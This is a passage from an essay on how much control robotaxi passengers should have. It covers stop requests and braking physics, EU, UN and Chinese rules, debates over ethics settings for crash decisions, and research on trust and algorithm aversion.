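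Most of these objections apply to steering wheels and pedals, and are much weaker against a button that passengers can press to request a safe stop. A sleeping passenger won't press it. A drunk passenger might press it for no good reason, but the software would still choose where to stop and check the traffic on the way there. The passenger doesn't need quick reactions or a license. If the software is the better driver, it is also better at pulling over, so Sparrow and Howard's argument is not a reason to take the button away.

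Good driving also doesn't protect passengers from some of the dangers they may face. *Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019), an industry paper on robotaxis, gives the examples of a fire in the cabin and a threat of violence from another passenger.

The button also creates risks. A needless stop on a freeway shoulder puts the passenger near fast traffic, and a child who ends a ride early may get out somewhere unsafe. *Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* proposes treating any use outside an emergency as misuse that companies should discourage through design or policy. That is reasonable for a control that stops the car abruptly, but too strict for an ordinary request to pull over, which a taxi passenger can make without giving a reason.

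NHTSA's plan to let each manufacturer choose its own method creates another problem, because a drunk or frightened passenger would have trouble finding the right button or screen menu in an unfamiliar car. The evidence about who rides in robotaxis is therefore a good reason to put the stop control in the same place in every car.

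## The case for limited passenger control, and what products and laws provide

A stop button lets a passenger end a ride without driving the car. A broader form of limited control also lets the passenger change the destination or add a stop, while the system controls steering, braking and lane choice.

### Decisions on different time scales

The engineering reason for this split is that some driving decisions have to be much faster than others. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's technical rules for approving driverless cars, calls the fastest ones "operational functions". These include small steering corrections and braking for a sudden hazard, and they happen on a scale of milliseconds. "Tactical functions", such as choosing a lane or judging whether a gap is large enough, take seconds. A passenger usually has minutes for "strategic functions",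 such as choosing a destination.

| Kind of decision | Time available | Example at the cones | Who decides under limited control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Minutes | Take a parallel street or end the ride | Passenger |
| Tactical | Seconds | Merge ahead of the van or behind it | System |
| Operational | Fractions of a second | Brake harder because the van has swerved | System |

Each kind of decision sets the goal for the one below it. If the route turns left at the next junction, the system looks for a gap in the left lane, then steers and brakes to reach it. A passenger can decide slowly on strategic matters, such as which street to take, with little harm because the car can keep driving while she thinks. But her tactical decisions may come too late to be useful. If she has been reading, the gap may close before she understands the traffic around her.

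The passenger also has information that the system lacks. The sensors measure the van's distance and speed more accurately than she can, but they can't detect that she has changed her mind about the trip or that another passenger frightens her.

The EU has since dropped the milliseconds and seconds from its definitions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an operational function makes tiny corrections or responds immediately to avoid a crash, and a tactical function plans and carries out maneuvers. The new definitions are probably more accurate, since a car sometimes has to choose between swerving and braking in less than a second. The change doesn't weaken the case for the split, because a passenger is too slow for either kind of function.

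Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022) propose a similar compromise as part of *EMMI*, a German research project on trust in automated cars. They cite studies in which people trusted automation more when they could overrule it, even if they never did. They also warn that someone who overrides the car without having followed the traffic could endanger road safety. Their solution is "indirect vehicle guidance", in which the user expresses a wish and the car carries it out. The paper describes what the project planned to build and test, so it is not evidence that the compromise works.

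Stopping is the hardest decision to fit into this division because it combines a strategic choice, whether to stop, with a tactical one, where to stop. A passenger who wants to get out because a man in the next car is threatening her cares as much about where the car stops as whether it stops. If the system is allowed to wait for a safe place, it could keep her in the car for miles. Passengers therefore need to know where the car will stop, and need a quick way to explain why that place is wrong.

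### How a stop request works

Suppose the passenger sees the cones from 150 meters away and wants to get out before the car reaches them. In a Waymo, she taps "Pull over" in the app or on the in-car screen, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. In effect, the tap replaces her destination with a nearby place to stop, without directly applying the brakes.

The software then looks for that place. It should rule out junctions, bus lanes and the strip of road beside the worker, and it has to check that the car can reach the place it picks through the traffic.

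Next, the car slows down and pulls over. EU rules treat the passenger's command as a request for this "minimal risk maneuver". The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared unless it has a severe fault. At that constant rate, it needs about 22 meters to stop from 30 mph and 106 meters from 65 mph (*v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the starting speed and *a* is the braking rate). The car also has to signal to the people inside and to other road users that it is stopping, for example with its hazard lights.

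The European Commission requires that passengers have a way out of a stationary vehicle and that automatic doors unlock by themselves in an emergency when it is safe. In a Waymo, passengers pull the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it, a company spokesperson told The Daily Dot.

Waymo's support staff may call to check that the passenger is all right, unless the ride was about to end. In the EU, the car may drive off again only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the reason for the stop is gone.

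This process is too slow when the car is 30 meters from the cones. The gentle stop takes 22 meters, so the car would have to start braking within about half a second, and the passenger would need longer than that just to find the button. A stop request is useful when she sees a danger early or wants to stop for a reason unrelated to danger.

### Where it can fail

On a freeway, the nearest safe place to stop may be far away. If roadworks have closed the shoulder and the next exit is a mile ahead, a car traveling at 65 mph takes 55 seconds to reach it. During that time, a passenger who has asked the car to stop could think it hasn't registered her request. A message such as "Stopping at the next exit, about one minute" would help her see that it has.

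Near a rail crossing, a difference of a few meters can make a stop deadly. If she presses the button 25 meters before the tracks, a gentle stop could leave the car on them. The car should usually cross and pull over on the other side, but if a queue of traffic leaves no room there, it should brake harder and stop before the tracks. To choose correctly, the software has to recognize the crossing and predict whether the queue will move. The EU rule about driving off again could also be dangerous here, because a car stopped on the tracks would have to complete its checks before clearing them.

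A stop request fails most seriously when the software has misread the scene, because the request doesn't correct the error and the software uses the same sensors and classifications to choose a stopping place. In the construction zone that Elliot Slade's Waymo entered, the software might have selected the empty closed lane as a good place to pull over.

If a car is about to stop in the wrong place, a remote employee might notice the mistake. Where a manufacturer's safety plan relies on remote staff, the EU requires cameras that show them the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings, and an audiovisual link that lets passengers call them. A call could help if someone answers in time.

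### Why stopping in the lane can be worse than driving on

A car that stops immediately doesn't have to find a safe place to stop, but it shifts much of the risk to the traffic behind it. Suppose a robotaxi and the car following it are both traveling at 65 mph (29 meters per second). The passenger presses an emergency button, and the robotaxi brakes at 7 meters per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard.

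Both cars need the same distance to stop once they start braking, so the second driver avoids a collision only if he is at least 1.5 seconds behind. If he is one second behind, he hits the robotaxi going about 23 mph faster than it is. If the robotaxi slows at 4 meters per second squared instead, the same driver can stop in time.

The danger continues after the robotaxi stops. It is now a stationary obstacle in a lane where other cars are going 65 mph, and each approaching driver has to notice it from more than 100 meters away. If it had kept moving with the traffic until it reached an exit, those drivers would not have had to react. The passenger is also in more danger than before, whether she stays in the car or gets out.

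Hard braking can hurt other passengers too. If a frightened passenger in a driverless shuttle pressed an emergency button, the sudden braking could throw others to the floor. The EU rules generally limit vehicles designed to carry standing or unbelted people to a horizontal acceleration of 2.4 meters per second squared, although an emergency may justify more.

An immediate stop is much easier to justify at low speed, when the danger is straight ahead. Braking at 7 meters per second squared from 30 mph stops the car in about 13 meters instead of 22, which could save the worker behind the cones. A company could therefore build a button that makes the car brake hard on a slow street and pull over on a freeway. The passenger would have to know this in advance, or she might expect the wrong response.

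### What robotaxi passengers can do now

Waymo passengers have roughly the limited control described above. They start the ride and can adjust their seats and windows, but they may not use the car's other physical controls. They can also change the destination or add stops at any time, according to a company statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. If someone threatens them, they can call 911 through the app, which also alerts support staff.

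"Pull over" is a command listed below the cabin preferences on the in-car screen. Passengers should find it easily when calm, but might not when frightened. Waymo tells riders that the car will find a safe spot unless they cancel the request. It doesn't promise a time limit or mention staff approving or refusing the request.

A passenger can feel trapped even if the car's controls work. A woman told The Daily Dot that Waymo let her and her companions out only after they threatened to livestream on social media. Waymo replied that they had pressed the button to pull over, that the car had stopped beside a 30 mph road with a sidewalk, and that they could have left at any time. A passenger who pulls the handle once and doesn't know that a second pull opens the door could believe that the car has locked her in.

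Waymo's advice is different when the car stops by itself. In 2024, Waymo told riders that the car might pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road, and that they should stay inside with their seat belts on and contact support. This is sensible on a busy road, where the car may only need a moment to plan how to proceed. It was bad advice for the passengers on the San Diego rail crossing, who got out. The rule to stay in the car needs an exception for immediate danger, and passengers have to know about the exception in advance.

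Passengers in a Zoox or a Tesla Cybercab depend even more on the software and the company's staff, because the car has no wheel or pedals. A call for help may also have different results depending on the company, since Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort and Waymo's mostly give advice. In Wuhan, Baidu's passengers could open the doors of their stopped cars, but some needed the car to move.

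### The European Union's rules

EU law requires the automated driving system to give occupants "means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop the fully automated vehicle" (Regulation 2022/1426, Annex II, point 6.3). Manufacturers can use a button, a screen or some other method.

The system must stop the car "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. The passenger controls whether the car stops, but not where. The regulation sets no deadline for the stop and doesn't require an emergency brake that passengers can use. It goes further than the American brake proposal, which leaves a passenger's means of stopping the car to the manufacturer.

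The regulation also covers two kinds of trained helper, one inside the vehicle and one outside. Neither may drive in that role, but both can do more than a passenger:

| Person | While the vehicle is moving | After it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Request a stop; call remote staff, if the safety plan includes them | Get out |
| On-board operator | Request a stop; change the route or stopping points | Confirm a maneuver that the system proposes; ask the system to move the vehicle at up to 6 km/h |
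| Remote operator | The same, if it is safe | The same, if it is safe; open powered doors |

The 6 km/h (4 mph) provision is designed for a vehicle that has stopped in a bad place. An operator can ask the system to move it somewhere better nearby, using whatever capabilities still work. A manufacturer may also let a person drive the vehicle by hand at the same speed after a minimal risk maneuver. The system must still detect obstacles and help the driver stop, unless it has failed. This would suit a car stranded on an elevated road, where a passenger's case for driving is strongest.

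The EU does not allow an occupant to take over the driving while the car is moving in the vehicles this regulation covers. Some of them are "dual mode", meaning that a person can drive them or leave the driving entirely to the system. They may switch between the two only when stationary, so an occupant who distrusts the car at 60 mph has to get it to stop before she can drive.

The 2026 amendment left these provisions unchanged but added rules for cars that park themselves, which may travel at up to 30 km/h. One new test checks what happens when a person inside uses the driving controls while the car is parking itself. The car must then continue according to the strategy that the manufacturer has declared, so the manufacturer decides in advance what the passenger's override will do.

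These rules apply only to a small market so far. For uses other than parking, the European Commission still limits each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. Researchers may find it hard to learn how passengers use their power to stop the car. The system must record each minimal risk maneuver and, "as appropriate", the reason for it, but the list of events has no separate category for passenger requests.

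### The United Nations rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which reprints a UN News story. The United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom support the rules.

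The forum approved two texts because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. One of them, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, is a Global Technical Regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) confirms. It does not bind drivers or carmakers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement, including the United States, is expected to start adding some or all of the text to its own rules. A country that finds it can't gives written notice of the reason.

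The second text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to an agreement whose members recognize one another's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the agreement's member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

Passenger control falls within the subject of these rules, since NHTSA lists safe interaction between the user and the system among the draft global regulation's main topics, but NHTSA's summary doesn't specify what a passenger must be able to do. Japan's representative told the forum in March that both texts rely more on safety management, monitoring and a "safety case" than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A safety case is a manufacturer's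 documented argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough. This approach allows many designs but makes it harder to guarantee that passengers will find the same stop control in every car.

China has published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A passenger's stop request on a fast road should follow the same order of preference.

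## Whether passengers should choose how the car weighs lives

If the van beside a passenger's robotaxi swerves toward it half a second before impact, neither a stop request nor an override can help her. She would probably need longer than that just to understand what is happening, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research group in practical ethics, points out on its blog that there may be no time to use an override. The software therefore has to choose between taking the hit and steering through the cones toward the worker. She can share in that decision only by choosing a rule before the trip for the software to apply.

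That advance choice could take several forms. After Elaine Herzberg's death, Frischmann and Selinger, a law professor and a philosopher, imagined a truck dropping propane tanks in front of a self-driving car and listed rules the car might follow. Under one rule, the owner takes a morality test when buying the car, which then does whatever best fits the answers. Under another, the car favors whoever has paid most for a new kind of insurance. Frischmann and Selinger argue that better computing can't settle which rule is right, so a person has to choose. Most of the debate is about a simpler ethics setting, which determines how strongly the car protects its occupants.

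### Millar's argument for letting the user choose

Jason Millar, a philosopher then teaching at Carleton University in Canada, made an early case for ethics settings in *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014). In his example, a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant.

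Millar thinks this "tunnel problem" has no correct answer. A very old driver might always choose to die to save the child, while most people might choose not to swerve, and he considers both choices reasonable. An engineer who picked one outcome for every car would be making an arbitrary choice.

Millar argues that this is in effect an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, and doctors leave such decisions to the patient. A patient decides, for example, whether to have chemotherapy or whether staff should attempt CPR if his heart stops. Doctors call it paternalism to impose a treatment without consent, and Millar argues that engineers do much the same thing when they impose an outcome on drivers.

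In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) argues that a car can act as a moral proxy by carrying out a moral choice on someone's behalf. If the manufacturer writes the rule for that choice, the car is the manufacturer's proxy. Millar thinks it should be the user's, because the user's life is at risk. He expects designers to ask users only about choices serious enough to need consent, not about every possible crash.

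The medical comparison fits the child's case poorly. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only his own life, but a driver who sets the car to protect himself also decides that the child will die. The comparison therefore supports letting an occupant accept death to spare someone else, but not letting him impose death on someone else. The consent argument for a stop button has the same limit. Many people would want to set the car to protect themselves. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a poll in which 64 percent of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

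Self-sacrifice is also more complicated when the occupant isn't alone. A father who sets the car to spare pedestrians makes that choice for the daughter beside him too.

### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes how an ethics setting might work, using an imaginary knob with three positions. In the altruistic position, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In the egoistic position, it always saves its passengers, however many others die. In the impartial position, it minimizes the number of deaths and settles ties by a default or at random. The knob has no effect when the passengers are safe. In that case, a car that has to hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by hits the one.

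These positions assume that the car knows who will die. Since a real car would have only probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. It gives the passenger's life a weight *x* between 0 and 1 and the life of a person outside the remaining weight, 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each person's weight by that person's probability of dying and takes the course with the lower result. In these examples, based on theirs, swerving endangers the passenger and going straight endangers a pedestrian:

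| Weight on passenger | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Weighted risks | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 and 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Goes straight |

The ratio *x*/(1 − *x*) is the weight the car gives the passenger's life relative to the pedestrian's. At *x* = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much. At 0.95, it counts 19 times as much, so the car would spare the passenger a 10 percent risk of death even if doing so were certain to kill the pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow this, and suggest that each country limit how selfish the setting can be. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

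Even an impartial knob setting has to be based on a moral theory. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 90 percent chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60 percent chance. Going straight causes 0.9 deaths on average and swerving causes 1.8, so a utilitarian car goes straight. Contissa and colleagues contrast this with a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben, who follows John Rawls in judging each option by how the worst-off person fares. Leben's car swerves, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 60 percent instead of 90. Contissa and colleagues find this hard to accept. Someone who didn't know which of the four people she would be would be twice as likely to die if the car swerved (45 percent) as if it went straight (22.5 percent).

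Their main reason for giving passengers the knob is that the alternatives also have problems. If manufacturers chose the setting, they would probably favor passengers, who choose which car to buy or hire. If the state imposed an impartial setting, many people might refuse to use the cars.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller (2017), whose paper Bracanović quotes, argue that personal settings would put everyone in more danger, including the people who chose selfish settings. They describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when all are selfish than when no one is.

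For example, suppose two commuters, Ana and Ben, each face a risk of 10 units when both cars are impartial. A selfish setting cuts its owner's risk by 1 and raises the other person's by 2:

| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car is impartial | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 12, Ben 9 |
| Ana's car is selfish | Ana 9, Ben 12 | Ana 11, Ben 11 |

Ana can reduce her risk by choosing the selfish setting, whether Ben's car is impartial (from 10 to 9) or selfish (from 12 to 11). The same is true for Ben, so both choose the selfish setting and end up with a risk of 11. Each would have a risk of only 10 if both chose the impartial setting, but neither can bring that about alone.

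In a city of 1,000 commuters, the harm would be harder to notice. If Ana's selfish setting spread the same 2 units over the other 999 people, each would face only about 0.002 units more. If all 1,000 made the same choice, each would still end up at 11 units.

Gogoll and Müller expect even generous people to switch to selfish settings once they realize that others are taking advantage of them. They therefore want the government to require every car to follow the same rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

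The argument assumes that a selfish setting adds more risk for others than it removes for its owner. That is sound if the impartial setting minimizes expected deaths, because no other setting can then lower the total. The assumption that everyone bears the risk equally is weaker. Suppose Ana takes robotaxis everywhere and rarely walks, so other people's selfish settings add only 0.5 to her risk. When everyone is selfish, her risk is 9.5, which is better for her than 10. A pedestrian who never rides is exposed to the added risk without getting any of the benefit. The mandatory rule would still reduce the total risk, but it wouldn't be in everyone's interest.

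Gogoll and Müller's argument also depends on people caring mostly about their own risk and paying nothing extra for a selfish setting. A high enough insurance premium on such settings could deter people from choosing them without a ban, but rich passengers could then buy protection that puts others at greater risk.

### What people say they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people would choose cars that put their passengers' lives first. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with 182 to 451 participants in each. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each participant 25 cents.

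In the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval was only 23 percent when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian, and it rose with the number of people saved.

People answered differently when the researchers asked what they would buy. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, such as a relative, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at any cost and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to minimize deaths, even though participants still rated the sacrifice as moral.

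Respondents also didn't want the law to require the sacrifice. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing it stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten people. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

These answers fit Gogoll and Müller's prediction that people would choose selfish settings, but they are weak evidence of what customers would do. The participants weren't a representative sample and had no money at stake. The scenarios made the passenger's death certain, whereas a real car would add a tiny risk to a trip that might already be safer than driving. The researchers also asked about buying a car, and robotaxi passengers might think about the setting no more than they think about a taxi driver's morals.

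If the reluctance is real, a mandatory setting could lead to more deaths. Suppose that driverless cars would prevent 800 of a country's 1,000 road deaths a year, and that an impartial rule would prevent 5 more. If the rule put off enough customers to delay the cars by a month, about 67 people would die as a result, and the rule would need more than 13 years to save that many. These numbers are invented, but Bonnefon and colleagues share this worry about regulation. They also caution that public opinion may change.

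### The German rules

Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a Catholic bishop, to write ethical rules for these cars. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) sets out 20 rules. They put human life above animals and property, and strictly prohibit choosing between victims based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition. This prohibition would rule out part of what Millar wanted to respect, because his elderly driver could not have a car that sacrificed her for a child but not for an adult.

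The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It explained the difference by comparing such programming to a compulsory vaccine, which may harm a few people but beforehand lowers everyone's risk, including theirs. Programming a car to minimize injuries could be acceptable for the same reason if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. A selfish ethics setting would not meet this condition, because it protects passengers by endangering people outside the car.

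Under another rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. This seems to protect the worker behind the cones, so a passenger could not set her robotaxi to steer into him. But the commission refused to require occupants to sacrifice themselves. It could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and its choice affects only how many of them survive.

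The commission was wary of letting either programmers or the state decide. In its view, a programmer's decision would be made by an outsider even if it were correct, and a state that prescribed the right answer would be paternalistic. That sounds close to Millar's view, but the commission did not conclude that users should choose a setting. It held that a real choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can program it in advance in an ethically unquestionable way. A passenger who chose a setting weeks earlier would have known no more about the situation than the programmer did.

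The German government adopted a plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act followed in 2021. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

Bracanović goes further than the commission and argues that cars should have no rule for choosing one life over another. He thinks a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and a mandatory one lets the state use people this way too. He compares mandatory settings to a policy of killing healthy patients for their organs, which might save more people than it killed but would make everyone afraid of hospitals. But a car without such a rule still has to do something when the van swerves. If it always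 braked in its lane, its passenger would usually be the one harmed, and the designers would have known that when they chose that response.

### From rare dilemmas to everyday risk

Many critics think this debate focuses on a situation that hardly ever happens. Investigators have not reported a choice between lives in any of the fatal crashes described earlier. Uber's software failed to predict that Elaine Herzberg would walk into the car's path. It did not weigh her life against the operator's, and no ethics setting would have corrected its prediction.

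Bonnefon and colleagues accept that such dilemmas may be extremely rare, but expect some to occur once there are millions of self-driving cars. Rahwan, one of those colleagues, gives a better answer in his talk *What Moral Decisions Should Driverless Cars Make* (2020). He says the critics take the scenarios too literally. A real car will compare probabilities, and a small change of direction may slightly raise the risk to its passengers and lower it for pedestrians, or the reverse. Engineers have also started to bring ethics into ordinary path planning, as in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

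Cars make trade-offs of this kind on every trip. If the robotaxi moves half a meter to the left as it passes the worker, he has more room and the van has less. If it slows from 30 to 20 mph for 200 meters, the passenger loses about 7 seconds, but the car could stop in about 6 meters of hard braking instead of 13. Uber made a similar trade-off when it delayed emergency braking, which reduced false alarms but increased the risk to people ahead of the car.

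Each of these risks is tiny, but a fleet repeats them constantly. If each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides passed close to ten people on foot or on bicycles, its cars would make about 208 million such passes a year. If leaving slightly less room added one serious injury per 100 million passes, about two more people would be seriously injured each year. No passenger would notice the difference, so somebody has to look at the whole fleet to decide whether the time saved is worth the added injuries.

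Passengers could still have a say in some of these choices. A passenger who asks the car to slow down near the worker mostly delays herself, but if she asks it to hurry, she puts him at risk. A good taxi driver would agree to the first request and refuse the second, and a robotaxi could do the same.

The German commission gave some support to greater freedom. It said that a free person may make unreasonable choices, including driving aggressively, and that safety does not always come before freedom. But it was discussing drivers who take back control of the car, and with it responsibility for how they drive, whereas a robotaxi passenger takes on neither.

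Caution can also endanger others, since a car doing 45 mph on a 65 mph freeway forces drivers behind it to brake or change lanes. A company could therefore offer a narrow range of driving styles, while public rules set a minimum level of safety for people outside the car. Without that minimum, passengers would face Gogoll and Müller's dilemma again. Each could save a few seconds by choosing the faster style, but all of them would face faster cars when walking.

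## How fatal crashes and the power to override affect trust

Driverless cars can reduce injuries only if people are willing to ride in them. Supporters of passenger control often expect an override to make people more willing, because they may trust a car more if they can overrule it. Even if an override does increase trust, the extra trust may not be justified.

### Feeling, use and warranted reliance

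Many studies of automated cars use a definition from the researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who describe trust as the attitude that a machine will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable.

Trust is different from use. A passenger who trusts robotaxis may take the bus because it is cheaper, and one who distrusts them may still ride in one at 2 a.m. because nothing else is running. Trust is also different from warranted reliance, which matches how well the car drives. Two passengers asleep in robotaxis may feel equally calm, but the one on a quiet street has much better reason to be calm than the one whose car is entering a closed freeway lane.

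Tanevska and colleagues asked participants to imagine two trips, one on a highway where another car merged dangerously and one on a suburban street where the self-driving car slowed for no visible reason. People who trusted the car on one trip tended to trust it on the other (a correlation of 0.58), but how much driving they would leave to the car on one trip did not predict how much they would leave to it on the other (a correlation of almost exactly zero). A survey that asks people whether they trust self-driving cars may therefore reveal little about how much driving they would leave to the car on a particular road.

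### Why people abandon software that errs

People may lose confidence in software faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants.

In the first experiment, people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read real applicants' data, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each student would rank in the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own errors, another saw the model's errors, a third saw both, and the last skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

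The other experiments varied this design. Two replaced the students with US states, which participants ranked from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers.

| Experiment | Participants | Choice | Model's average error | Humans' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Model or self | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | Model or self | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
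| 3a | 410 | Model or self | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Model or self | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | 354 | Model or another person | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

The model was more accurate every time. But in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had watched it work were less likely to bet on it. This was true even of people who had watched it beat the human, although in experiment 3a the difference for them could have been due to chance.

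People judged human errors less harshly than the model's. In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. People's average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

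The last experiment most resembles the choice between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi, because participants could bet on either the model or a stranger. Seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. Overall, though, they chose it more often than people in the first experiment, who could bet on either the model or themselves. Passengers who never drive may therefore accept a robotaxi more easily than keen drivers do.

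Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people often prefer algorithmic advice to human judgment, and point out that people routinely take it on routes, films and dates. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, which is not a general dislike of software. In the 2015 experiments, most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose to use it. A robotaxi company may find it easier to sell someone a first ride than to win back a passenger like Elliot Slade after a frightening one.

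### How a little control changes the choice

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. They told 288 participants that a model for predicting students' math scores was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept all of its forecasts or none, 32 percent used it. The share rose to 76 percent when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 percent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

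A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's output. When they couldn't adjust it at all, 47 percent used the model. With a limit of 10 or 5 percentiles, 71 percent did, and with a limit of 2 percentiles, 68 percent did. People wanted some control, but how much they had made no detectable difference to whether they used the model.

The third experiment tested how 818 people responded after using the model for a while. Those who had been able to adjust it were more satisfied. For the next round, 30 percent of them chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12 percent of those who had never been allowed to adjust it. The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they may have chosen differently partly because they hadn't seen their own errors.

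In the next round, people who made limited adjustments to the model's forecasts had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as the 18.2 for people who used the model alone. The average error was about 20 for people who adjusted the forecasts freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. Limiting adjustments helped because it kept people close to the model's forecasts, which were more accurate than their own.

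People also rely more on another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others a person's. The option to adjust the forecasts raised use of the person's from 21 to 41 percent and of the algorithm's from 46 to 69 percent. People seem to want some say over any adviser, which may be part of why they like being able to tell a taxi driver to stop.

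### From forecasts to a moving car

These results are a better argument for giving passengers a small amount of control than for giving them a steering wheel. If people care about having some control but not about how much, letting them ask the car to stop might make them nearly as willing to ride as letting them take over fully. This is only a prediction, because the results come from a forecasting task, which differs from a car ride in several ways.

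A participant in the forecasting experiments who changed a forecast by 2 percentiles could add at most 2 percentiles of error. The harm from a small steering change isn't limited in this way, since a car that moves half a meter to the left might be fine or might hit a van. A passenger's request to stop is more like the forecast changes, because the software still limits what the request can do.

The participants also risked only a few dollars, and nobody was afraid. Fear could make a passenger care much more about how much control she has, especially if she has imagined the car failing to stop.

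The model also made large errors again and again, whereas a robotaxi passenger may take hundreds of rides without noticing any. She has less reason to lose confidence, but an error she does notice may frighten her badly.

People in the experiments used their control regularly. In the group that could change the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, those who chose the model changed them by about 5 on average. A passenger, however, would leave an emergency control alone on nearly every ride, so any reassurance would have to come from knowing it was there.

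### Does an unused override build trust?

Oetermann and colleagues claim that an override raises trust even when passengers don't use it. Their only source is a conference paper, Schaefer and Straub's *Will passengers trust driverless vehicles?* (2016), and they don't report the size of the effect or the number of participants. The claim is plausible, but one experiment from before robotaxis were in general use is weak evidence on which to base their design.

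Some people expect an override to reassure them. In focus groups about automated buses, Zoellick et al. (2021) found that participants saw control as a way to build trust. This view conflicts with theories of trust that treat the two as opposites, on the grounds that someone who controls a machine has less need to trust it.

Both views can be right. A new passenger may rely on the stop button as a safeguard while she learns how the car behaves, and after 50 uneventful rides she may no longer think about it. The theorists describe a passenger who keeps her finger on the button because she has learned nothing that reassures her.

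*Older Adult Willingness to Use Fully Autonomous Vehicle (FAV) Ride Sharing* reports a similar mixture of views. Four respondents wanted an override. One of them wanted it as a safeguard against poor engineering, and added that a sufficiently well-engineered car wouldn't need one because it would notice dangers long before a person could.

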